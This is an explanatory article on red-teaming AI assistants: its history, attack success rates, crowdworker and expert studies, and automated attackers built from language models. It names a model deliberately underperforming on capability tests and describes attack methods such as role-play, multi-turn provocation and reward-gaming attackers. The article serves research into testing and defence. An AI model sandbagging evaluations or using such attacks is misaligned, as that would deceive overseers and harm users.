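# Red-teaming as evidence that AI assistants are harmless: methods and limits

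## What red-teaming is and what a claim of harmlessness says

Red-teaming an AI assistant means trying to make it produce harmful output to find, measure or reduce its failures. The attackers may be the developer's employees, hired specialists, paid crowdworkers or volunteers, and other language models now generate some attacks. Developers use red-teaming to find problems before the public does. Increasingly, they also present the results as evidence that an assistant is harmless, reporting how many times testers attacked it and how few attacks produced harmful output. To judge how far such a figure supports the claim that the assistant is safe in use, readers also need to know what the testers did and what "harmless" means.

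### How a language model becomes an assistant

A language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text. The result, called a base model, only continues whatever text it receives. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1, a large model from Meta, continues with George W. Bush, then adds the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and some unrelated calendar facts. Tülu 3, a model with further training, gives the name and the dates in office, then stops.

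That further training has several steps. In instruction tuning, developers show the model many questions with good answers, so that it learns to answer where a base model would ramble. They then ask people to choose between pairs of responses and use the choices to train a preference model (Lambert and many others call it a reward model), which takes a response and returns a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the assistant generates responses to a large stock of prompts, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters so that the tokens in high-scoring responses become more likely. A developer can also use a preference model without changing the assistant's parameters, through rejection sampling, in which the system generates several responses and shows only those with the best scores.

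What the assistant learns depends on which responses people choose. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early project at the AI company Anthropic in which testers saw two responses at each turn of a conversation and picked the more harmful one. The preference model learned to give such responses lower scores. The researchers did not define "harmful", because they considered the concept too complex and subjective, and left testers to judge for themselves.

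A refusal is a response in which the assistant declines a request. Developers teach refusals either with examples for the model to imitate or with comparisons in which the harmless response is preferred. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, points out that an assistant that refused everything would be harmless but useless. Developers therefore also train for helpfulness, and the assistant can err either by complying with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one, which is called over-refusal. This training changes how the assistant tends to respond but does not necessarily remove what the base model learned, and much of red-teaming is a search for wording that still draws out that knowledge.

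The model is also only part of what the public uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes the model (GPT-5, for example) from the system around it (ChatGPT), which may include filters that block harmful inputs or outputs. Testing the model alone is therefore different from testing the finished product, and an attack that works on one may not work on the other.

The same prompt can get different answers from an AI assistant because the software normally draws each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens, and at temperature zero the software always picks the most likely one. Even then, a commercial service's answers can vary, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions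 slightly affects the total. On a busy server, that order depends on how many requests the machine is processing together. The resulting tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the software picks, which then changes the rest of the text.

An assistant may refuse a harmful request once and fulfill the same request later, even though nobody has changed the assistant. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) objects to safety tests that sample one response per prompt, because they treat that response as the assistant's settled behavior. A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that a single sampled response to it shows the harmful behavior. If that probability is 2%, the assistant will pass a single-response test 49 times out of 50 on average.

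### From war games to chatbots

Accounts of the origin of the term "red-teaming" differ slightly. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game the Prussian army used to rehearse battles in the early nineteenth century, with blue pieces for the Prussians and red for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) credits the US military, which assigned some of its own people to play the enemy in exercises. They were called red because the enemy during the Cold War was the Soviet Union. The idea of appointing an opponent from one's own ranks is older. Gillespie and colleagues mention the Devil's Advocate, whom the Catholic Church appointed from the thirteenth century to argue against candidates for sainthood.

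Computer security adopted the practice in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency began sending independent evaluators against its own classified systems. In the 1990s such groups were often called "tiger teams". The US standards agency NIST still defines a red team in military terms, as a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack" (quoted in *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks*, 2025). *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how criminals and hostile states might exploit the technology, proposed extending the practice to AI. Chat assistants hardly existed then, and the report's main candidates for red-teaming were AI-enabled hacking and adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs that fool a model.

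In 2022 Ganguli and colleagues described red-teaming as probing a language model for harmful outputs, by hand or automatically, and then updating the model to avoid them. The release of ChatGPT that November made the term common well outside security circles. Less than a year later, more than 2,000 volunteers attacked the leading chatbots at DEF CON, a hacker convention in the United States.

The term "red-teaming" has come to be used loosely. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming methods, adopts a definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that covers almost any structured probing of an AI system for harmful capabilities, outputs or infrastructural threats. Majumdar and colleagues argue instead that AI companies have narrowed the practice to a search for flaws in finished models, when it began as a way to question a whole plan, including whether to build the system at all.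 In response to the confusion, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) lists questions that any exercise should answer, including what exactly is being tested, which adversary the testers have in mind and what counts as success. The same questions are worth asking of a published result, because without the answers, a statement that a model was red-teamed tells readers little more than that someone tested it in some way.

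### Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

A red team in the older sense succeeds when it finds a flaw that nobody knew about, and it produces a list of things to fix. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe the work of Microsoft's AI red team in these terms and insist that it is different from safety benchmarking, which compares models by running them through a common set of questions. A red team can find new kinds of harm, which benchmarks miss because they measure kinds that somebody has already thought of.

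A list of the holes a red team has found doesn't show how often each one would produce a harmful response. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that after a prompt draws a harmful response, the team may not know how likely that prompt or a similar one is to draw another. The team also doesn't know why the prompt worked. A hole in ordinary software is usually easier to handle, because an engineer can reproduce it, explain it and judge how serious it is.

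More recently, red-teaming has also been used to produce a number, usually the attack success rate (ASR). This is the share of attack goals that a judge counts as achieved, given a stated number of attempts per goal. The judge is the person, classifier or language model that decides whether a response is harmful, and judges make mistakes. Testers may use a fixed prompt set, which they write in advance and do not change in response to the target's answers, or an adaptive attacker, which is a person or model that reads each answer and revises the next attempt.

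In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compare an ASR to the survival rate in a clinical trial. The survival rate describes the patients in the trial, but doctors care about it because it is also an estimate for patients outside the trial. It can only be such an estimate if somebody has specified which patients those are. An ASR likewise needs a stated population, which means specifying the kinds of harmful goals, the conditions for the attacker and the standard of success.

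Finding failures and estimating how often they occur require different methods. A tester looking for failures tries the attacks most likely to work and abandons those that lead nowhere, so the share of attempts that succeed reflects the tester's skill and persistence as much as the assistant's behavior. Estimating a rate requires sampling according to a plan, even if most of the results are uninteresting. Suppose one team sends an assistant 10,000 typical customer questions and gets 3 harmful answers, while another team spends a week on a single forbidden goal and achieves it. The first team can correctly report a rate of 0.03% and the second a rate of 100%, for the same assistant in the same week.

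### Three things "harmless" can mean

The two imaginary teams were testing different claims. "Harmlessness" can refer to at least three claims, and an assistant can satisfy one while failing the others.

The claim that an assistant is rarely harmful to ordinary users is about its harm rate, the true probability that a response drawn from a stated set of uses is harmful. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish adversarial users, who try to defeat the safeguards, from benign users, who encounter harmful content by accident. They think the same content is probably worse when a benign user encounters it. One of their cases is a person in distress who asks a chatbot for advice. To estimate a harm rate, testers need conversations that resemble real use, which attacks by design do not. The claim also needs to specify what rate counts as "rarely" and how many responses the service gives. At one harmful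 response in 100,000, a service that gives ten million responses a day produces a hundred harmful ones.

The claim that an assistant is **resistant to determined attackers** is about how much effort misuse takes. Security engineers try to make breaking a system take more effort than it is worth, since they don't expect to make it unbreakable. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how a developer might test this. (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting.) The safety case argues that the assistant, with its safeguards in place, does not raise the expected amount of large-scale harm above a set threshold. Experts on the threat write a representative set of harmful requests. Red team members try to get the assistant to fulfill them, and the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against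 time spent for each member. The developer then adjusts the curves for protections that the exercise left out, such as account bans, and extrapolates to estimate how much work misuse would take, which an attack success rate (ASR) without a record of effort cannot provide.

**Unable to give dangerous help at all.** An assistant that knows nothing useful about making a pathogen is harmless in that respect even if it never refuses. *Safety Cases* (2024), a framework for arguments of this type, gives three reasons someone might fail to steal a diamond: he is an infant, he is in jail, or he is a man who does not steal. The infant represents inability, and an argument for inability disregards refusals and filters. A red team works out how someone could cause a catastrophe with the model's help and designs safer stand-in tasks that a capable model should be able to do. The developer then trains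 the model on those tasks, using human demonstrations, and checks whether it still fails, because a refusal would not show whether the model can do them.

The last of the three claims, that the model is incapable of causing harm, is the most reassuring, but it is becoming harder to make as assistants grow more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Once developers can no longer claim that a model is incapable of harm, they have to argue that its safeguards work, and the quality of the red-teaming matters much more.

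### Why one failure outweighs many passes

Suppose a company claims that its customer-service assistant never discloses a customer's home address. A tester tries forty approaches without success. On the forty-first, the assistant prints a real customer's address, and a colleague who repeats the attempt gets the address too. The claim is now false, no matter how many times the assistant refused before or refuses afterward. Repeating the attempt guards against a faulty log or a misread answer, but it need not work every time, because the assistant's responses vary.

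Even if all forty-one approaches had failed, or ten thousand had, the claim could still be false, because the tester cannot try every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> prompts of exactly twenty tokens. Most are gibberish, but the meaningful ones are still far too many to test. Even for a prompt the tester did try, a refusal is only one sampled response, and almost no test could distinguish an elicitation probability of one in a million from zero.

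The asymmetry is this sharp only because the claim contains the word "never". A claim that the harm rate is below one in a thousand can still be true after one failure, or several. Failures and passes then both count as evidence by degree, and the strength of a clean result depends on how many tests there were and how the testers chose them. For claims about resistance to attackers, the significance of a failure depends on how much effort the attack took. A novice succeeding within five minutes seriously undermines the claim, whereas a success that took a team of specialists several months may be just what the developer predicted.

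Showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability is much harder than showing that it has one, which only requires having it perform the stand-in tasks. Failing those tasks doesn't prove inability because, as *Safety Cases* points out, better prompting sometimes brings out abilities that earlier tests missed, and a more advanced model might deliberately perform below its ability.

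## Attacks written by crowdworkers and other human testers

Much of the early evidence on how often chatbots produce harmful output came from crowdworkers, people who do short online tasks for pay through platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Attacking a chatbot takes no special training, so researchers could collect thousands of attacks from them. But the attacks crowdworkers try depend on their instructions, pay and knowledge, so the success rate depends on the workers as well as the chatbot.

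### Attacks on a filter, then on chatbots

In an early project at Facebook AI Research, *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to attack a classifier, a program that labeled messages offensive or safe. Workers tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier would label safe. "Offensive" meant anything that would not be OK in a friendly conversation with someone you had just met online. Workers could earn five points a round, with two tries for each point, and the points had no cash value. After collecting 1,000 offensive messages that the classifier had labeled safe, the researchers retrained it on them and opened the new version to attack.

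The average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 against the original classifier to 2.56 and then to 1.6. Of the offensive messages workers wrote with no classifier to beat, 18.2% contained a word from a list of profanities. In the third round of attacks, 1.2% did, and workers relied on devices such as negation and figures of speech.

The average score climbed from 1.6 back to 2.89 when the researchers let workers place their message at the end of an existing conversation, where an innocent sentence can become a cruel reply. This happened even though the researchers had by then retrained the classifier on the third round's messages as well. The score of 1.6 therefore didn't show that the classifier was robust in general, because retraining had protected it mainly against the kind of attack it had been trained on.

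The same laboratory next studied chatbots in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), which introduced Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a dataset of 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. In each conversation, which ran to about 14 messages, a worker tried to provoke a bot into an unsafe reply and marked each reply as safe or unsafe. Three other workers then checked the labels. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and the bots wrote a third of those.

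Xu and colleagues also studied what helped workers elicit unsafe replies. Many workers began by swearing at the bot, which existing filters caught easily, so the researchers rewrote the instructions to suggest open questions on sensitive topics. In their statistical model, the new instructions doubled the odds that the attacking worker would mark a reply unsafe, but raised the odds that later checkers would do so by only about a fifth. The odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 15% with each further message, or roughly fivefold between the second message and the fourteenth. Workers also improved from one conversation to the next, and those who stayed for many conversations had been better than the rest in their first.

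Because of these effects, Xu and colleagues cautioned against ranking the bots by the raw rate of unsafe replies. They compared them on a fixed set of 180 conversations, replayed to each bot. The basic chatbot gave acceptable replies 55% of the time. The figure was 94.4% with a classifier that had been trained on the workers' attacks and changed the subject when it detected trouble, and the best system reached 96.6%. These figures somewhat overstate the systems' safety, since the test conversations came from the same collection as the training data, and the attackers in a replayed conversation cannot react to the bot's new answers. The researchers left open whether a failure rate of 3.4% under attack was acceptable. They also noted that all their raters were English speakers in the United States, and that a rule requiring several raters to agree may discard remarks that offend only a minority.

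### Anthropic's collection of 2021–22

Between November 2021 and June 2022, Anthropic ran a similar exercise at nearly seven times the scale. Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 workers in the United States, 307 through Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Each task consisted of five conversations. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 per task and could finish at least two an hour, so they could earn at least $15 an hour, California's minimum wage. Upwork workers earned $20 an hour. Crowdwork alone cost at least $60,000.

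The researchers instructed workers to "make the AI behave badly" and gave them a short list of possible topics. They asked workers to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep each conversation to one topic. Before starting, each worker described the planned attack in a sentence or so. The researchers asked for four exchanges, though many conversations were shorter and a few were longer. They assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which model they were attacking.

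Workers chose the more harmful of two responses at every turn. This produced the comparisons that the researchers wanted for training, but it also gave each attack twice as many chances to get a harmful response, which can raise the success rate considerably. If every response independently had a 5% chance of being harmful, a four-turn conversation would contain a harmful response 19% of the time with one response per turn and 34% of the time with two. An ordinary user typing the same words sees only one response per turn, and so has fewer chances of getting a harmful one.

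After each conversation, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, and the workers judged about 35% of attacks successful.

The exercise produced 38,961 attacks on four types of model, each in three sizes: 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). The table gives the number of attacks on each.

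| Model type | How it produced responses | 2.7B | 13B | 52B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | A base model, shown one sample conversation so that it would answer as an assistant | 1,151 | 2,587 | 1,414 |
| Prompted | A base model, shown 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | 2,044 | 2,174 | 17,739 |
| Rejection sampling | The prompted model wrote 16 responses, and the worker saw the two that scored as least harmful | 1,445 | 1,263 | 1,273 |
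| RLHF | The prompted model, trained further to produce responses with high scores | 2,498 | 2,292 | 3,081 |

### The preference model as trainer and judge

The 52B prompted model received almost half of the attacks because the researchers used those conversations to train the preference model, which also learned from separate comparisons of helpfulness. Such models are usually trained so that the gap between two responses' scores predicts how likely people are to prefer the higher-scoring one. A gap of 1 corresponds to about a 73% chance. The scores therefore rank responses but have no natural zero, and a rise in the average score does not correspond to any particular fall in the harm rate.

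The researchers then used the preference model in two of the four types, rejection sampling and RLHF, and to grade conversations with all four. They graded each conversation by its lowest-scoring response, so that one bad answer counted even if the assistant behaved well before and after it.

### What the two measures found

By the preference model's scores, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they got larger, and at 52B they matched rejection sampling. The other three types showed no trend with size. The workers' ratings, however, showed no clear trend with size for any type, including RLHF.

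Rejection sampling was an effective defense by both measures, and the hardest type to attack by the workers' ratings. Ganguli and colleagues thought that its responses tended to be harmless because they were evasive. A worker who gets only vague answers records a failed attack, so the attack data cannot show whether the assistant declined sensibly or avoided an awkward question that deserved an answer. Xu and colleagues had guarded against this problem by also asking people which bot they would rather talk to at length, and found that their filter did not make the bot significantly less appealing.

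Prompting hardly helped on either measure, and at 52B the plain model even scored as less harmful than the prompted one. This surprised the researchers, because in their earlier tests with a fixed prompt set, the same kind of prompting had made models less toxic, especially large ones. They suggested that the fixed prompts were less adversarial than a person who keeps pushing in conversation. If so, the earlier result was correct for those prompts but a poor guide to how the models would behave under attack.

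Even the better-defended model types produced many harmful responses. RLHF and rejection sampling improved the average score, but the distributions still had a long tail of very low scores.

### Does the trend with size hold up?

The study's best-known result is that RLHF models become harder to attack as they get larger. This result is based on the preference model's scores, which RLHF trains models to raise. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they expected RLHF models to do well on this measure by design. A larger model may simply be better at producing whatever the preference model rewards, including responses it scores too highly. The researchers also paired each RLHF model with a preference model of the same size, so the trend cannot be attributed to the assistant's size alone.

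The workers' ratings offer a check because the preference model did not produce them, and they did not show the trend. They may have been too unreliable to show it. To measure their reliability, the researchers had three reviewers rate 500 attacks on the 52B prompted model and 500 on the 52B RLHF model. They then calculated Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Among the original attacker and the three reviewers, kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no, counting 3 and 4 as success, and to 0.55 when they also excluded the attacker's rating.

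If raters call 35% of attacks successful, the share in the workers' own ratings, a kappa of 0.49 means that two raters disagree on nearly one attack in four. They agree on about 77% of attacks, whereas two raters guessing at random in the same proportion would agree on 54.5% (0.35² + 0.65²). The raters' disagreement is unsurprising, because the instructions didn't define harm. Such vagueness is still common, and *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found that few red-teaming papers define harmfulness in their own terms.

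Random disagreement, however, tends to cancel out over thousands of attacks. The RLHF models received more than 2,000 at each size, so a large trend should have been visible in the workers' average ratings. Systematic disagreement would still skew those averages. For example, a worker who struggled against a strong model might rate a small concession as a success. Workers also asked for things they may not have been qualified to judge, such as instructions for making explosives or drugs, where a confident answer may be useless in practice.

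The study may also have understated the benefit of RLHF. The researchers needed attacks on the prompted model to train the preference model, and they needed the preference model to build the RLHF models, so workers attacked the RLHF models later. Some workers may have been more practiced by then, and Xu and colleagues had found that practice helps.

The researchers did account for some other differences by fitting a statistical model that gave each worker a separate baseline and adjusted for the recruiting platform and for how harmful the planned attack sounded. The main results held. They also held when the researchers adjusted one measure for the other, so larger RLHF models scored better even among attacks that the workers had rated alike. The preference model may have detected a real improvement that the workers missed, or it may have given high scores to habits that the RLHF models learned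 by being trained on its scores. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, so it supports only the narrower finding that larger RLHF models got better scores from the preference model. Later comparisons of model sizes have had to return to the broader question of whether the improvement is real.

### Fifty people and their habits

About 50 of the 324 workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, an average of about 620 each. The other workers averaged fewer than 30. A person who writes hundreds of attacks tends to reuse ideas, so the later ones add less information than the total suggests.

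Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this loss. If each person contributes *m* observations, and the correlation between observations from the same person is ρ, then *n* observations in total are worth about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Even with a correlation of 0.05, assumed here for illustration, the 31,000 attacks from the 50 busiest workers would give researchers only as much information about the average attacker's chance of success as 970 attacks from 970 different people. The separate baselines in the statistical model solve much of this problem for comparisons between model types, but they cannot supply the attacks that other people would have thought of.

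Pay also encouraged repetition. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned a fixed amount per task, so they could raise their hourly income by reusing a template that took seconds to refill. Some workers repeatedly asked for an insulting term for a group of people, changing only the group and the first letter of the word. These near-duplicates increase the count of attacks without testing much that is new.

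Other attacks were missing altogether. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to obtain malicious programs, even though the models' training data had included Python code. They could have mentioned code in the instructions but had chosen to say little, to leave room for creativity. The lack of role-play attacks, in which the attacker asks the assistant to play a malevolent character, was more serious. Anthropic's own staff found informally that these worked on the RLHF model, but the released dataset contains none, so the measured success rate did not reflect a kind of attack that the researchers knew could succeed. Within a year or so, role-play was among the most familiar ways of attacking a chatbot.

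In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how much the instructions matter. They took the instructions from five real exercises, including those of Ganguli and Xu, and rewrote them into 45 versions that named different harms more or less precisely. They gave each version to the same attacker model, which produced 22,500 attacks. Changing the area of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, close to the 1.31 for changing the target model. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples, compared with 14.4% when they didn't.

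The result for worked examples is less certain than the one for areas of harm, because the instructions came from five exercises, and those that gave examples also differed from the rest in other ways. The attackers were also language models, and people may respond differently, although Xu and colleagues had already found that instructions affected human workers. Feffer and colleagues conclude that a low success rate in some area of harm partly reflects the instructions, and that an exercise cannot rule out harms that nobody told the testers to look for.

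### Who the workers were, and what protected them

Only 115 of the 324 workers answered Anthropic's demographic survey. Of these, 94 identified as white, 10 as Black, 3 as Asian and 1 as Hispanic. Nearly two-thirds had a college degree, about twice the national share, and nobody was under 25. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers could not check whether attacks or judgments of harm varied with people's backgrounds.

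The work involves reading and writing unpleasant material, so the researchers consulted people who had looked after content moderators at large technology companies. They explicitly warned the workers, advised them to take breaks, and let them choose their own topics and stay within what they found tolerable. The reviewers, who read other people's attacks, had further protections. The researchers recruited them only from Upwork, paid them by the hour, gave them a shared chat channel with the research team, and let them preview and skip conversations.

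Fifteen reviewers returned 49 responses to a well-being survey. On a scale from 0 to 4, their ratings averaged 0.31 for feeling upset, 0.16 for feeling hostile and 1.73 for feeling attentive. These figures are reassuring, but they come from a small group that had daily contact with the researchers. Ganguli and colleagues mention similar surveys and informal feedback from the much larger group on Mechanical Turk but give no comparable table.

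Some of these protections affect what the dataset covers. In the 1,000 attacks that reviewers labeled by topic, the most common labels included discrimination, hate speech, violence and bullying, while child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and terrorism were among the less common. Workers who are free to avoid distressing subjects will probably avoid these, so a small number of recorded failures on self-harm is weak evidence of how an assistant would respond to a suicidal user. The moderation experts recommended hourly pay because quotas add to the stress, and it would also have removed the incentive to use templates. Anthropic was able to follow that advice for the review work, but most of the attackers were still paid a fixed rate per task.

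### Experts, assigned harms and more languages

Human red-teaming has since become much more varied. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 38 exercises with human testers, alongside 190 automated methods. The testers ranged from members of the public to licensed professionals, and their incentives ranged from fixed pay to prize money. Some exercises lasted half an hour and others two weeks. Competitions and specialist teams have taken over much of the search for the most difficult attacks. Other organizers have focused on recruiting people who know things that American crowdworkers generally do not.

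A good example is an exercise on cultural bias run by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how 54 experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies came to Singapore from nine Asia-Pacific countries in November 2024. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online in December. In workshops beforehand, the experts from each country chose the kinds of bias that mattered most there. India's list included caste, and South Korea's included physical appearance. The testers attacked four code-named models in English and in a regional language.

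The organizers trained annotators to judge the attackers' claims, using a written guide to what counted as harmful. They drew up the guide in consultation so that it would match expectations in each country. In person, testers submitted 2,209 responses that they considered biased, and the annotators accepted 1,335. Online, the annotators accepted 1,887 of 3,104. In both cases they rejected about four in ten of the attackers' claimed successes, which shows how much a rate based on self-ratings, like the 35% in Anthropic's study, depends on who does the rating.

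Prompts in regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the successes in the in-person event, and English for 30.6%. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, while noting that the testers' fluency may have influenced the result. The percentages also leave out failed attempts, so they would look the same if testers had simply tried more prompts in their own language. Testers needed just one prompt in 86.1% of the successful cases, but the organizers had designed the scoring to encourage single prompts because these are easier to turn into automated tests.

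The organizers told testers to write as a benign user would, and the exercise shows that ordinary-looking questions can draw biased answers, especially when they invite a flattering generalization about a group. IMDA concludes that bias is not uncommon in everyday use, but the exercise does not measure how often biased answers reach ordinary users, who are not looking for bias and have no points to win.

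A second exercise in January 2026 fixed two of these problems. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), more than 80 testers from 14 countries, with backgrounds from cybersecurity to sociology, had three hours to make AI applications reveal hidden information. To succeed, they had to submit the exact hidden text, so nobody had to judge whether a response was harmful. Each tester faced the same seven challenges in English and in a regional language, and IMDA calculated success rates over all attempts. Three of the four classes of technique succeeded more often in the regional languages, in one case 53% of the time compared with 22% in English. The fourth, which relied on social and cultural cues, succeeded less often in the regional languages (26%) than in English (38%). These comparisons are more reliable than those from 2024, but they cannot confirm the earlier finding about bias because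 they measure data leaks in simulated applications.

Assigning harms in advance, as the 2024 exercise did, prevents the kind of oversight that left code out of Anthropic's data, but the list of harms can itself be incomplete. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study of researchers who do this work, describes one who considered a dataset representative because it had examples from every category in a published list of risks. A harm that the list omits is also missing from the dataset, and later projects that reuse the data inherit the omission. When Anthropic's reviewers sorted attacks into 20 topics, "Other" was one of the more common choices. Ganguli and colleagues suggested combining the two approaches, giving testers a list to make sure they cover known harms and some freedom to look for others.

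## Attacks written by language models

Language models can write test questions far faster and more cheaply than crowdworkers. Since 2022, researchers have used them to attack chatbots hundreds of thousands of times in a single study. Generating varied attacks is harder than generating many, because an attacker model that learns from its successes tends to repeat one kind of attack. Much of the later research tries to prevent this.

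### One model asks and another answers

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) sets out the basic method in three steps. An attacker model writes test questions, the target model answers them, and a classifier flags answers it scores as offensive. The researchers, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The attacker was also Gopher, without the instructions that made the target act as a chatbot. The classifier was a much smaller version of Gopher, which the researchers had trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, the crowdworker conversations that Xu and colleagues collected. The standard of offensiveness therefore came from crowdworkers, although no person wrote the test questions.

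The researchers compared four ways of generating questions. The simplest, zero-shot generation, uses no examples. They had Gopher continue the words "List of questions to ask someone", followed by the number 1. They kept any text with a question mark and removed duplicates until they had 500,000 questions. The classifier flagged the chatbot's replies to 18,444 of them, or 3.7%. The prompt didn't ask for provocative questions, and only 2.3% of the questions were themselves offensive, so some of the flagged replies were to inoffensive questions.

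In few-shot generation, the prompt also contained five of the zero-shot questions as examples. The researchers picked these at random but heavily favored questions that had already led to offensive replies. Under their formula, a question whose reply the classifier rated 100% likely to be offensive was about 22,000 times as likely to be picked as one whose reply it rated 0% likely. This method produced more offensive replies than zero-shot generation, with about the same variety of questions.

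For the supervised method, the researchers trained Gopher on the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies. They went through the data only once, to keep the model from memorizing it. The trained model drew offensive replies about as often as the few-shot version, but its questions were less varied.

The fourth method was reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the supervised attacker further, much as developers train an assistant with RLHF, but rewarded it with the classifier's score for the chatbot's reply. They also penalized the attacker for drifting too far from the model it started as. With the weakest penalty they tried, more than 40% of its questions drew an offensive reply. But 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible", because the chatbot answered badly when asked what it would do if nobody could see it, and training rewarded the attacker for returning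 to that subject.

The chatbot had not changed, so the jump from 3.7% to 40% mostly shows that it handled one kind of question badly. The developers would want to know about that weakness, but they could have learned of it from a handful of the questions.

The same three steps can test for other harms if the researchers change the prompt and the detector. Perez and colleagues searched the chatbot's replies to the 500,000 questions for runs of 13 words that also appeared in its training data, and found them in 1,709 replies. They then had Gopher write 100,000 questions asking for a phone number. The chatbot gave a phone number in 3,206 of its replies, and some of these were real helpline numbers that it presented in the wrong context. Writing a prompt for a new behavior usually took the researchers a few minutes.

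### How the questions compared with crowdworkers'

Bot-Adversarial Dialogue contains 2,598 crowdworker questions that open a conversation, so Perez and colleagues could compare them directly with the model-written questions. With a stronger penalty, the reinforcement-learning attacker wrote questions that were about as varied as the crowdworkers' and drew offensive replies about as often, with neither source better on both measures.

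The crowdworkers and the attacker models differed more in how they got their results. The crowdworkers' questions were themselves offensive 36% of the time, compared with at most 19% for any attacker model. The researchers listed the 100 phrases in the chatbot's replies that were most strongly associated with offensiveness, and 37 of them appeared nowhere in the crowdworker data. The attacker model therefore found failures that people had missed, but the count does not measure how many of the crowdworkers' discoveries the attacker model missed. Perez and colleagues recommend using automated attacks to complement human ones.

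### Why an attacker rewarded for success repeats itself

An attacker model rewarded only for its success rate scores highest by repeating its most effective kind of question. Suppose one kind of question draws an offensive reply 45% of the time, and a completely different kind does so 40% of the time. If the attacker asks the first kind with probability *p* and the second kind otherwise, its expected success rate is 0.45*p* + 0.40(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 1. The best attacker by this measure never asks the second kind, although anyone responsible for the chatbot would want to know about both.

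The penalty for drifting changes this. The attacker is usually trained to maximize its expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far its probabilities have moved from those of the original model. At the optimum, each question's probability is its original probability multiplied by e<sup>R/β</sup>, where R is the question's expected reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the two kinds of question in the example start out equally common, a β of 0.1 makes the first about 1.6 times as common as the second, and a β of 0.01 makes it about 150 times as common.

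A strong penalty therefore preserves variety but can lower the success rate. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, found that no setting of the penalty gave both variety and a high success rate, since a strong one keeps the attacker close to a model that may never have been good at attacking. They also point out that training reinforces whichever attacks happen to work early on, and nothing in the reward encourages the attacker to look for others.

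### Rewarding novelty

Hong and colleagues' solution was to reward the attacker for novelty as well as success. Their software kept every question the attacker had written during training and compared each new one with them in wording and meaning. To compare meanings, it used embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A question that resembled earlier ones received a smaller reward, so the reward for even a successful attack shrank each time the attacker repeated it. Against two chatbots without much safety training, this attacker produced more varied questions than earlier methods and also succeeded more often.

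Hong and colleagues then used an attacker with only 137 million parameters against a version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained with RLHF. Meta had reported that the model gave no toxic responses to a fixed prompt set. The attacker found 196 prompts that drew responses the researchers' classifier scored as toxic. Most of the examples in the paper, though, are odd but polite refusals. In one, the model tells the user that becoming a doctor isn't realistic because the user is a language model, and the classifier gives this a 94% probability of being toxic. At least some of the 196 prompts seem to have exposed errors in the classifier. This can happen whenever a classifier determines the attacker's reward, because the attacker gains as much from a harmless response misclassified as toxic as from a toxic one.

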